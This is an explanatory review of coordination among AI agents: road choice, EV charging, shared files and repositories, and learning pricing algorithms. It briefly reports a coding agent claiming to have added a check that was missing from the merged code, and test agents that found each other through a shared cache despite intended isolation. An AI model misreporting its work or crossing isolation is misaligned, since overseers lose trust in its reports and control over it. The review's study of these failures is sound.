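A warning can make crowding worse. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on that road, so if the agents split evenly, every trip took 60 minutes. All the agents remembered their own recent trips, and some groups also received a daily message.

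| Daily message | Typical travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

Nearly every agent changed roads each morning when there was no message, and the crowd moved with them. When agents received the warning, about 96% stayed on one road, apparently because they expected the other to fill up. When 47 agents used one road and three used the other, the larger group took 95 minutes, though any one of them could have switched and arrived in 26. The pattern was still there after 100 rounds.

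Warning only some agents worked better than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20, when five agents were warned and the rest saw yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when none were warned and 95 when all were. The warned agents avoided the emptier road while many of the others headed for it. Claude Haiku and Gemini also became less likely to follow the tip when warned, but they didn't all settle on one road.

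Groups of people stayed close to an even split with or without the warning. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

### Whether different makers are different enough

The server results suggest that agents from different companies would sometimes spread out on their own. Every model received the same prompt in the shared-record test, and no agent could see the others' choices, so the results for mixed groups can be calculated from each model's usual choices. Six Haiku agents and three Gemini agents would complete about 7.7 jobs on average, and three Haiku and six Gemini agents about 6.8. Both figures are higher than the 6.00 and 4.88 that the two models completed in groups of their own kind. The improvement depends on Haiku and Gemini happening to have opposite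 habits. Mixing Haiku with Sol or Opus instead would bring no improvement.

In the participation task, models from different makers often gave the same answer to the same identifier. Sol and the Gemini models did so 91% to 95% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance. Ezaki and colleagues compared the models' separate answers and did not test them in mixed groups.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on a small version of the El Farol bar problem. Three or four agents shared a resource with room for one or two. Larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%. If each agent had instead decided at random whether to use the resource, with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, they would have overloaded it 25.9% of the time with three agents and one place,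 or 31.3% with four agents and two places.

That comparison is harsh on the agents, because they scored points for making the winning choice, not for preventing overload. If they had all chosen at random, with odds set so that no agent could score better by changing its own, they would have overloaded the resource 50% of the time with three agents and about 57% with four. The smaller models' overload rate is in that range. The larger models overloaded the resource more often, although their runs also differed in other ways.

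Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports that combining model diversity with learning can increase overload. In groups of seven very small models, it did so when the resource had room for fewer than about half of them, but reduced overload when there was more room. However, the "identical" agents used for comparison each chose independently at random, with the right probability already set. The results therefore support private randomness more than they support using the same model throughout.

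### Cheap electricity and overnight peaks

In a home, the strongest common signal is often the electricity tariff. Rowland's *The emerging EV overnight demand peak* describes smart-meter data from 854 British homes during one week in November 2024. About 48% had an electric car and a charger, compared with around 3% of UK homes. Demand in the homes with electric cars jumped at 00:30, when one popular tariff became cheaper, and dropped at 05:30, when the cheap period ended. Rowland puts the overnight peak at twice the early evening peak when about half of homes have an electric car.

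Those households chose their own tariffs, and some people charge overnight because it is convenient. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that cheap hours cause the crowding. The researchers randomly assigned 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada, to three groups. One group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home between 10:00 and 14:00 or between 22:00 and 06:00. A control group received no such payment, and software scheduled charging for the third.

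To see how this would affect local equipment, Bailey and colleagues grouped the cars in tens, as if each ten shared a transformer. They added typical household demand and measured how far the total exceeded the transformer's capacity. The cheap hours reduced this excess by about 70% at peak times but increased it by 133% off-peak. The maximum demand from each group of ten cars was 24% higher than in the control group.

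The study used real charging data and simulated transformers. Timers and phone apps, rather than AI agents, probably controlled much of the charging. Agents from rival companies would produce the same peak if each tried to minimise its owner's bill. The peak might be sharper, because software would reliably charge a connected car at the cheap rate. Heat pumps that wait for the same rate would add to the peak.

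### The British random delay

Britain already requires home electric vehicle chargers to avoid starting together, under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, which came into force on 30 June 2022. The government wanted to reduce the risk to the grid from large numbers of chargers switching on or off at once, according to *The future is smart*, a summary of the policy by the law firm CMS.

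Under the regulations, a charger must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its charging rate. It draws a new delay each time, to the nearest second. It must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable. The owner can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply if the charger has already used an equivalent delay or is providing certain services to the grid.

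The same regulations also push chargers towards the same hours, because preset charging times must avoid 08:00 to 11:00 and 16:00 to 22:00 on weekdays. Owners can change these presets.

Suppose 20 cars on a street are plugged in when a cheap rate begins at 00:30. Each draws 7 kilowatts for four hours, which is close to the averages in the Alberta experiment. The table shows the expected demand from the chargers.

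| Time | No delay | Delay of up to 10 minutes | Delay of up to 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:30 | 140 kW | 0 kW | 0 kW |
| 00:35 | 140 kW | 70 kW | 23 kW |
| 00:40 | 140 kW | 140 kW | 47 kW |
| 01:00 | 140 kW | 140 kW | 140 kW |

With the default delay, one charger starts every 30 seconds on average, instead of all 20 at once. This gives the grid time to adjust, but the street still draws the full 140 kilowatts from 00:40 to 04:30. The longer delay only postpones the peak. If the cheap rate ends at 05:30, charging all the cars within those five hours takes an average of 112 kilowatts, however it is scheduled. Charging ten cars from 22:00 to 02:00 and the other ten from 02:00 to 06:00 would halve the peak to 70 kilowatts, but some charging would fall outside the cheap period. Rowland suggests giving different homes different cheap hours.

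The government has proposed extending the random delay to other appliances. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would replace the charger rules and cover many heat pumps, storage heaters and home batteries from 31 December 2027. In *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*, the department said it expected to put the regulations before Parliament in the second quarter of 2026.

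Scheduling can lower peak demand when a short delay can't. In Alberta, drivers in the third group said when they needed their cars, and the software staggered charging within each set of ten. Maximum demand was 17% lower than in the control group. Drivers overrode the schedule in fewer than 1% of cases, but 20 of the 70 cars left the scheduled group during the experiment, at least nine of them after password problems with Tesla accounts.

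## Leaving traces: coordination through shared files, memory and devices

A trace, such as a saved note or a changed thermostat setting, comes from another agent, unlike a tariff or a clock, which reaches every agent from outside. Biologists call coordination through traces "stigmergy", a word the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined in 1959 from the Greek for "sting" and "work".

### Termites, wasps and a programming language

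Grassé tried to explain why a colony's nest looks planned even though each insect seems to work as if it were alone. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) retells his answer, which is that the unfinished nest guides the builders. Termites drop scented pellets of soil, at first at random. Once a heap is big enough, its scent draws more termites, whose pellets strengthen the scent, and a pillar rises. If there are too few termites, the scent fades between visits and no pillar forms.

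One solitary wasp species builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, and the finished shape of each stage prompts the next. In a 1978 experiment, a hole in the neck of a half-built funnel led the wasp to build a second funnel on top of the first, because the hole looked like the nest entrance that normally prompts it to start building. Responding to shapes in this way also lets wasps cooperate without intending to because, as Theraulaz and Bonabeau point out, a wasp that can't tell its own work from another's can take over a nest at whatever stage the other left it.

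Computer scientists built a similar mechanism on purpose. *Generative Communication in Linda* (Gelernter, 1985) described a language in which programs share a store of entries. A program can add an entry, read one and leave it there, or take one out. It can add an entry without naming the program that will use it, and may finish running before that program starts. If two programs try to take out the same entry, only one gets it, so they can't both take the same job from a shared list.

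In *Coordination Languages and their Significance*, Gelernter and Carriero (1992) expected future systems to mix languages, machines and even people, and noted that programs running at different times already communicate through files. In Linda, their coordination language, a program finds an entry in a shared store by matching its name and form, so programmers have to agree on both beforehand. Agents from rival companies may have no such agreement.

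### Thirty-four times thirty-nine

The arithmetic experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, which produced the two unrelated answers called "eighth_term", tested whether language models would use each other's traces without being asked. All four agents in a run were copies of one model. The instructions described the shared store as part of the agent's own workspace, useful for saving intermediate results, and never mentioned other agents. At each step, an agent could list the entry names, read an entry, write one or submit its answer. Each agent had 20 steps and was instructed to check its workspace again before submitting.

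In one run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and another the digits of 659838. Both had to report the product of the two sums, but neither had the other's number.

| Step | Agent with 861298 | Agent with 659838 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lists the store and finds it empty | Lists the store and finds it empty |
| 1 | Saves C_B = 34 | Saves C_A = 39 |
| 2 | Lists the store and sees C_A | Lists the store and sees C_B |
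| 3 | Reads C_A and gets 39 | Reads C_B and gets 34 |
| 4 | Lists the store again | Lists the store again |
| 5 | Submits 1326 | Submits 1326 |

The run took less than three minutes. Before saving its half, the first agent noted that nobody had supplied C_A and that it would therefore store the result it had.

Abrahamsson and colleagues tested nine models this way. A second researcher in the group then rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without access to the original system. To prevent later changes, the two sides exchanged digital fingerprints of their files before comparing results. Contrary to the planned order, most of the original runs took place after their author had seen some early figures from the replication, although the instructions and settings were already fixed.

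The table shows how many runs had any agent open an entry that another had written, and in how many the two agents that each had half of the calculation both submitted the right answer. The totals vary because some runs dropped out, mostly after unusable replies.

| Model | Opened another's entry, original | Opened another's entry, replication | Both right, original | Both right, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
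| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | too few runs | 34 of 50 | too few runs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 15 of 49 | 8 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 12 of 49 | 1 of 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 1 of 96 | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
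| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Bigger or more expensive models were not more likely to coordinate. OpenAI's smallest model nearly always opened another agent's entry, Google's Pro model never did, and Anthropic's two models behaved in opposite ways. The replication found the same pattern, except that the rate for GPT-5.4 mini was much lower and nearly every GPT-5.4 run was lost.

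The second researcher had first used wording that told each agent outright that the other value was missing, and coordination was rarer in those runs. GPT-6 Astra's agents opened another agent's entry in 41 of 50 runs, and both got the answer right in only 13. Those runs also used different reasoning settings and stricter rules for accepting replies, so the wording may explain only part of the drop.

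### Three changes to the experiment

In November 2026, both researchers ran three further tests to find out what caused the coordination. In the first, they gave each agent a private store and left the instructions unchanged. In the second, they kept the store shared but removed the instruction to check the workspace again. The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, with 50 runs in each cell. Each cell lists the original count first, then the replication's.

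| Set-up | An agent saved its half | An agent opened another's entry | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store, told to check again | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Private store, told to check again | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Shared store, not told to check again | 28 and 23 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

With private stores, the agents still saved their halves every time. They checked the store more often than before, presumably because the missing value never appeared. The only change to the setup was that they could no longer see each other's entries, so the shared store must have carried the information.

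Timing explains the effect of the second change. Every agent with half of the calculation looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, and its partner typically saved something one step later. With the instruction, 99 of 100 such agents in the original looked again after that, and all 99 found and read the entry. Without it, no agent read an entry from its partner. Some had already submitted an answer, others were still working but never looked again, and in most cases the partner had saved nothing.

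An office might add that sentence to an agent's instructions just to make it more careful. The sentence determined whether GPT-6 Astra coordinated nearly always or hardly ever. The effect on GPT-5.4 mini was smaller in the original study (from 33 runs to 11) and absent in the replication, where many of its runs dropped out.

In the third test, the researchers put both halves in the store before the agents started. All four models tested found and used the value they needed. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had never coordinated in the main experiment, got both answers right in all 50 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 48. The replication had the same result, with no failures in the runs that counted.

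### Nothing saved, nothing found

To coordinate through traces, one agent has to leave something and another has to look once it is there. The models that rarely coordinated mostly failed to leave anything. No Gemini 3.7 Flash agent saved its half in any of the 100 original runs, and Claude Sonnet 5's agents did so in only 9 of 50, so a partner willing to use a saved result could still find nothing. In 493 of the 501 runs where a listing showed an agent someone else's entry, an agent opened one.

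Even when an agent saves a result, other agents may not see it. Gemini 3.8 Flash agents saved their half in 30 of 96 original runs, but a listing showed one agent another agent's entry in only three of them.

The agents probably weren't trying to help anyone. Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the written reasoning of 381 agents that had half of a calculation and opened another agent's entry. Only 21 mentioned another worker, agent or person, and none of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents did. The task had named a missing value, and they looked it up, much as a wasp continues a nest without knowing whose it is.

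### Name collisions, lost replies and tiny tasks

Agents can read each other's entries by accident. With the second researcher's wording, GPT-5 nano appeared to coordinate in 17 of 50 runs, although its agents never listed the store. They mostly chose names such as "calc" and "temp" for their own notes. In 61 of 76 cases, an agent went back to a name it had already used and got a value that another agent had since written over its own. Only two of the 17 runs still count as coordination if names the reader had used itself are excluded, and both agents got the answer right in none of the 17.

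A collision like this could do damage in a shared home. If a heating agent and a car-charging agent both save a number as "target", the heating agent might later read the charging agent's 80, a battery percentage, as a temperature.

The software around the models also changed the results. Each agent had to give its command in a fixed format, and a program called a parser extracted it. The early replication runs used a stricter parser, which rejected any reply with ordinary text before the command. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote such text, and all 50 of its runs dropped out. A looser parser would have accepted 308 of the 309 rejected replies, and the model later coordinated in every run that used one.

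When the second researcher ran GPT-5.4 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, the model often put several commands in one reply, and 49 of 50 runs were unusable. GPT-5.4 mini also combined commands. In one of the later tests, half of its rejected replies began with a command to save something, so the exclusions removed agents that were about to leave a trace and probably lowered the measured rate at which it left them.

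The tasks were also tiny and unusually favourable to coordination. The task text supplied both agents with the names C_A and C_B, and in 396 of the 615 times an agent read another's entry in the original, it used a name from the task. An energy-saving agent and a personal assistant would rarely start with matching labels for what they need from each other.

All four agents in a run used the same model, so nobody has tested how mixed groups would behave. The results suggest that if GPT-6 Astra had one half and Gemini 3.7 Flash the other, Astra would probably save its result, and Gemini could use it if it looked late enough. Gemini would probably save nothing, leaving Astra without the value it needed. One company's agent would then benefit from the other's notes and give nothing back, even though neither agent had decided on that arrangement.

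Two models that both save results and check again, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 4.5, might do about as well as copies of one model if the task supplies the names for the results. If they had to invent the names, one might save a result as "digit_sum" while the other looked for it under "C_A". They would then have the same trouble as models that read a lit bulb in opposite ways.

### Coding agents in one repository

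For a coding agent, any file in a shared project may be a trace that another agent left. Coordinating through these files works well if the agents take turns, but causes trouble if they work simultaneously. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes three problems that arise when several agents use one folder: one agent overwrites a file that another is editing, tests fail because of another agent's half-finished change, and the agents compete for the lock on git's index, the list of changes that will go into the next saved version.

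The usual remedy in 2026 is to give each agent a git worktree, a separate working folder linked to the same project history. This stops agents from overwriting each other's files, but they also can't see each other's unfinished work, so any conflicts stay hidden until someone merges the results.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents working separately with one agent doing all the work. The two agents each added a different feature to their own copy of the same program. They could message each other, and software merged their changes at the end. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both leading models in 2025, succeeded in only 25% of tasks this way. A single agent building both features succeeded about twice as often.

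In some failures, both agents wrote the same function, and the merge overwrote parts of one version. In another, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported adding it, but the merged program didn't contain it. Its partner had relied on the promise and couldn't inspect the other copy. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent had been told clearly what its partner was doing but proceeded as though that work wasn't happening.

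On a smaller set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell as the number of agents grew, from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Newer models have the same difficulty. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 155 tasks in which two agents serve developers who haven't spoken to each other. For example, one developer might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization while the other wants it in descending order, and both requests affect the same line of code. In other tasks, the two pieces of code have to work together, such as when one function has to read data that the other returns.

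| Claude Opus 4.8 | Requests clash over the same code | Pieces have to fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

Each agent usually did what its own developer asked, but failures appeared when the two sets of changes were combined. Telling an agent that another was also at work made little difference.

Traces seem to help when agents work in turn. Pairs completed around half the tasks when the second agent started from the code the first had left, compared with about a third when both worked at once. But with 100 agents, one might have to wait for 99 others. Mediratta and colleagues also gave simultaneous agents either a shared file for updates or a way to send messages, but neither made up much of the difference. Agents often read the updates too late or not at all, much as GPT-6 Astra's agents missed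 each other's entries when nothing prompted them to look again.

Similar problems appear in public code, though the data can't isolate their cause. For the *AgenticFlict* dataset (2026), Ogenrwot and Businge simulated merging pull requests from five coding agents into the main version of each project. Xu and colleagues report that 27.67% of those pull requests conflicted with the main version. In Xu and colleagues' own comparison of simultaneous pull requests, 84.4% of the files in conflict contained program code. Only 3.9% were lists of required software packages, which people often expect to be the main source of conflict.

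### Locks and a record of finished work

A lock reserves a file or a task so that other agents leave it alone. *Before the Pull Request* tested locks in a simulation with 32 simple programs that picked jobs from a common pool. One group had no coordination, one used locks, and one combined locks with a shared record of finished jobs.

| What the programs had | Finished work that repeated a completed job | Conflicting edits | Different jobs finished per round |
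|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and a record of finished jobs | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Locks prevented two programs from doing a job at the same time, but once the first had finished and released the lock, another could repeat the job. Linda avoids this because taking a job from the store also removes it from the list.

If two agents each add a label to the same task in an ordinary file, the later save can erase the earlier label without warning. The tool in the simulation stored entries in a way that kept both labels.

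These figures come from the tool's developer, and the programs were much simpler than language models, so real agents might repeat far less work. They might also ignore the locks, which are advisory and can't keep an agent out.

Some commercial coding tools have agents claim a file before editing it. *AgentRoom* (2026) lists Cursor's editor, Anthropic's Claude Code and JetBrains' AI Assistant among them. In the paper's main tests, agents claimed files this way, and none of the merged changes contradicted each other in meaning. An earlier system that let agents edit the same text simultaneously had such contradictions in 5% to 10% of cases. But a claim made in one company's tool doesn't stop another company's agent from editing the file unless that agent knows where to look for the claim.

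Many people avoid the problem by dividing the work themselves. In interviews for *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 people who ran several AI sessions at once said they split tasks so that the agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One who misjudged the split spent more time reconciling the differences than doing the jobs one after another would have taken.

### Separate, name and log

Abrahamsson and colleagues advise treating any cache, scratch folder or memory service that agents share as a communication channel, whatever its designers intended. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI test agents found each other through a shared software cache, although the company had meant to keep them isolated.

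Agents that have no reason to share should have separate storage. A model's reluctance to leave notes is poor protection, since Gemini 3.7 Flash readily used a value already there. Separation can be less complete than it looks. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), worktrees still share the project's git data. In most set-ups, if a user tells Claude Code in one worktree to stop asking permission for a command, that approval applies in all the others.

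Where sharing is useful, entries need names that show whose they are and what they mean. Entries named "heating/target_celsius" and "car/target_percent" can't overwrite each other, and an agent from another maker has some chance of interpreting them correctly. If several agents might pick up the same job, the store should also record whether it is finished.

The log should record who wrote each entry and who read it. An administrator could then set an alert for when one agent reads another's entry, excluding cases where an agent returns to a name it had used itself. Some shared things can't be separated. A thermostat, for example, has one setting for everyone, so the household depends on a log that shows which agent changed it and when.

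## How learning algorithms come to keep prices high

An assistant and an energy-saving agent that keep reversing each other's thermostat changes may, over time, settle into a pattern that neither maker designed. Economists have studied this kind of repeated reaction mainly among sellers, whose software sets a price, records rivals' prices and the resulting profit, and then sets the price again.

Pricing is easier to study than heating because profit gives each agent a clear score, and economists can calculate both the price that competition would produce and the price that would suit the sellers best. A thermostat has no such reference points. Sellers can also see each other's prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out that a simple automated query returns any Amazon product's current and past prices. They also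 cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon products, in which over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015.

### The standard market

Most of the simulations use the market that Calvano and colleagues chose, or a close relative. Each seller offers one product, which costs 1 to supply. Customers pick one of the products or buy nothing. A cheaper product attracts more customers but not all of them, because the products differ. Economists call this logit demand. If seller i charges p<sub>i</sub>, its share of all customers is

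q<sub>i</sub> = exp[(2 − p<sub>i</sub>)/0.25] / (1 + Σ<sub>j</sub> exp[(2 − p<sub>j</sub>)/0.25])

The 2 is the product's quality, and the 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 sets how different the products are, and a smaller number would make customers switch more readily. The seller's profit is (p<sub>i</sub> − 1)q<sub>i</sub>.

When all sellers charge the competitive price, none can gain by changing its own price alone, so it is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly price gives the sellers the highest joint profit. For four sellers, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) puts the competitive price at 1.33 and the monopoly price at 2.05. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from under 2% at the competitive price to 24% at the monopoly price.

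The collusion index shows where the sellers' average profit π lies between those two cases:

Δ = (π − N) / (M − N)

N is a seller's profit at the competitive price, and M is its profit at the monopoly price. With four sellers, N is 0.082 and M is 0.201, so an average profit of 0.165 gives an index of 0.70. The index can also be low when prices are very high, because sellers who charge far more than the monopoly price lose so many customers that their profits fall.

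### The patience condition

A seller that cuts its price while the others stay at the monopoly level takes many of their customers. In the four-seller market, its best cut is to about 1.61, which raises its profit for that period from 0.201 to about 0.355. It will keep its price high only if cutting would reduce its later profits enough to outweigh this gain.

Suppose that every seller charges the monopoly price until someone undercuts, and that all of them then charge the competitive price for ever. Economists call this rule a grim trigger. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a seller gives to profit one period ahead. At δ = 0.9, a profit of 1 in the next period counts as 0.9 now. Keeping the high price is worth

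M + δM + δ²M + … = M/(1 − δ)

Undercutting earns D once and N in every later period, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping the high price is at least as good if

M/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the patience condition:

δ ≥ (D − M)/(D − N)

| | Two sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| Monopoly price | 1.93 | 2.05 |
| N, profit at the competitive price | 0.223 | 0.082 |
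| M, profit at the monopoly price | 0.337 | 0.201 |
| D, profit from the best undercut | 0.412 | 0.355 |
| Lowest δ that sustains the monopoly price | 0.39 | 0.56 |

Four sellers need more patience than two because each has more customers to win by undercutting.

The same condition applies to the two assistants that share a hot-water tank. Their scores in the earlier example are D = 8, M = 6 and N = 3, so the threshold is (8 − 6)/(8 − 3), or 0.4. If both assistants weight tomorrow's score at least 40% as much as today's, they could therefore sustain the considerate outcome without being instructed to.

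Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because charging the competitive price every period remains an equilibrium however patient the sellers are. Each agent also has to notice when another breaks the pattern. In the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), a seller with poorer access to market data can't reliably detect undercutting, which raises the patience needed to sustain high prices. The less patient of two sellers is also more likely to undercut. An energy-saving agent has a similar problem if it can see that the thermostat changed but not who changed it.

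### How Q-learning works

The agents in most of these simulations use Q-learning, a method that finds good actions by trial and error, and have no built-in knowledge of repeated games. Each agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in and a column for each action it can take. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total future profit from taking that action in that situation.

In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, two sellers each choose from 15 prices. A situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 cells. After each period, the agent updates only the cell it has just used:

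new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a the price charged, π the profit earned and s′ the new situation. The last term is the highest estimate in the new situation's row. The learning rate α sets how far the agent moves from its old estimate towards the new evidence. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is 5. If the agent earns 0.3 and the highest estimate in the new situation's row is 5.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04.

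An agent that always charged the price with the highest estimate would never find out whether another was better. The agents therefore explore, sometimes picking a price at random. In the main experiment, they start by choosing entirely at random and explore less over time. They still explore about 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2% after a million.

### The 2020 experiment and its forced price cut

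Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session once neither agent's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods. The agents didn't communicate and weren't programmed to cooperate. They ended with an average collusion index of 0.85 in the main experiment, and the average ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across all the learning and exploration rates tested. When both agents settled on the same constant price, that price was most often about 1.78, roughly two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

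High prices alone could mean that the agents had learned badly. Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. To look for punishment, Calvano and colleagues kept the strategies the agents had learned and forced one agent to cut its price for one period.

If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller responded by dropping to about 1.54. The seller that made the cut also kept its price low in that period, although it could have raised it. Both then raised their prices back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the discounted profit of the seller that made it by 3% to 4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The agents never learned a grim trigger, presumably because a random price would soon have triggered it and kept both at low prices.

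Two further tests supported the same conclusion. The index fell to 0.16 when the agents gave little weight to the future (δ = 0.35). It was also close to the competitive level when the agents had no memory of past prices and so could not punish anyone.

Adding sellers or complicating the market weakened the effect but did not remove it. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. When one seller's unit cost was a quarter of its rival's, the index was 0.71. Letting a seller enter and leave at random weakened the effect most, lowering the index below 0.60 and making many price cuts profitable.

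### Collusion or bad learning

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) reports high prices in a market where punishment was impossible, because the two agents had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Each unit cost 2, customers would pay up to 10, and everyone bought from the cheaper seller, so competition should have pushed the price down to just above 2.

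| What the agents updated after each period | Median final price |
|---|---|
| Only the estimate for the price they had charged | 8.34 |
| The estimates for every price, given what the rival had charged | 2.13 |

At 8.34, each seller serves half the customers and earns about 3.17. Either could earn almost twice as much by charging slightly less, but neither does, because their estimates of the profit from lower prices are out of date. Each tried those prices when its rival was charging even less, sold nothing, and lowered its estimates. Once both happen to charge the same high price and earn a good profit, neither has a reason to try the lower prices again.

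Most of the problem disappeared when Asker and colleagues programmed the agents to assume that raising a price never increases sales. Final prices then ranged from 2.03 to 3.84. A real pricing program would probably include at least this assumption, since any shopkeeper knows it.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also attributed apparent collusion to the algorithms' imperfect exploration rather than their sophistication. They studied algorithms that operate batteries, an example closer to a home. Without communicating, these algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. A later paper by Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, *Collusion by mistake*, found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the ones that only seemed to collude, so better software might bring prices down.

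In their reply, *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accepted that some high prices are "spurious" and traced them to one way of exploring prices. Asker and colleagues had set every starting estimate too high, so an agent kept trying each price until the results lowered its estimate. When Calvano and colleagues used neutral starting estimates and had the agents explore at random, agents without memory learned to charge about 1.07 for a product that cost 1. Agents that had memory and gave enough weight to future profits earned over 80% of the monopoly profit and punished price cuts.

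The disagreement narrowed but did not end. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023), the longer version of their study, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes report that random exploration lowered prices only a little. Their agents' estimates still started too high, which may explain the difference. They also found that patient agents with memory kept prices above the competitive level even when the agents updated every estimate, though well below the prices reached under the cruder rule. Punishment, or something that looks like it, therefore seems to explain part of the effect, and poor learning another part.

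In *Artificial Collusion*, first circulated in 2022, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that companies wouldn't choose agents that learn this way. The results require competitors to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings and the same list of prices, even though a firm could earn more by using something else. Competitors would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise so closely. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) likewise found that a seller facing a learning rival often earns more with a simple rule, such as undercutting the lowest price, than with a learning algorithm of its own.

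Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, let the companies choose how much their Q-learning agents explore. In every equilibrium of that choice, both companies still earned more than they would under competition. So a self-interested company would not necessarily fix the exploration problem. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) adds a proof for any number of Q-learning sellers. It gives conditions under which high prices lock in once exploration ends, and a minimum probability of this happening.

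### A second look at the punishment

The most direct challenge to the punishment explanation came in October 2026, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the two-seller market and then switched off learning. They reproduced the high prices and the response to a forced price cut. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which should have benefited its rival. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price anyway, to about 1.51 on average, and both sellers later returned to their usual prices.

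The structure of the strategies explains this. With learning off, the last pair of prices completely determines the next, so the sellers follow a fixed path through the 225 situations. In 89% of the pairs of sellers, every path led to the same final price or cycle, so the sellers would have returned to it after any disturbance, whoever caused it and whether or not it hurt the rival. Calvano and colleagues found a similar structure in 92% of their sessions and described it as a way of restarting cooperation.

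A single price cut was still unprofitable in 92% of the pairs. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable long-run plan against each partner's fixed strategy, and it earned 17.5% more than the agents' usual play. The agents had stopped exploring and never discovered this plan. Real deterrence would also have made it unprofitable. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the 2020 experiment, the gain was 10.4%.

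The agents also failed to cooperate with a partner that would punish them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each agent with a program that kept prices high until undercut, then permanently charged the competitive price. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut it. The agents' tables could hold a proper punishment rule, since one written by hand fitted the same format.

These findings are strong evidence against the idea that each agent helps keep prices high by threatening to retaliate. But the prices are still high, and buyers pay them whatever the cause.

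### New partners

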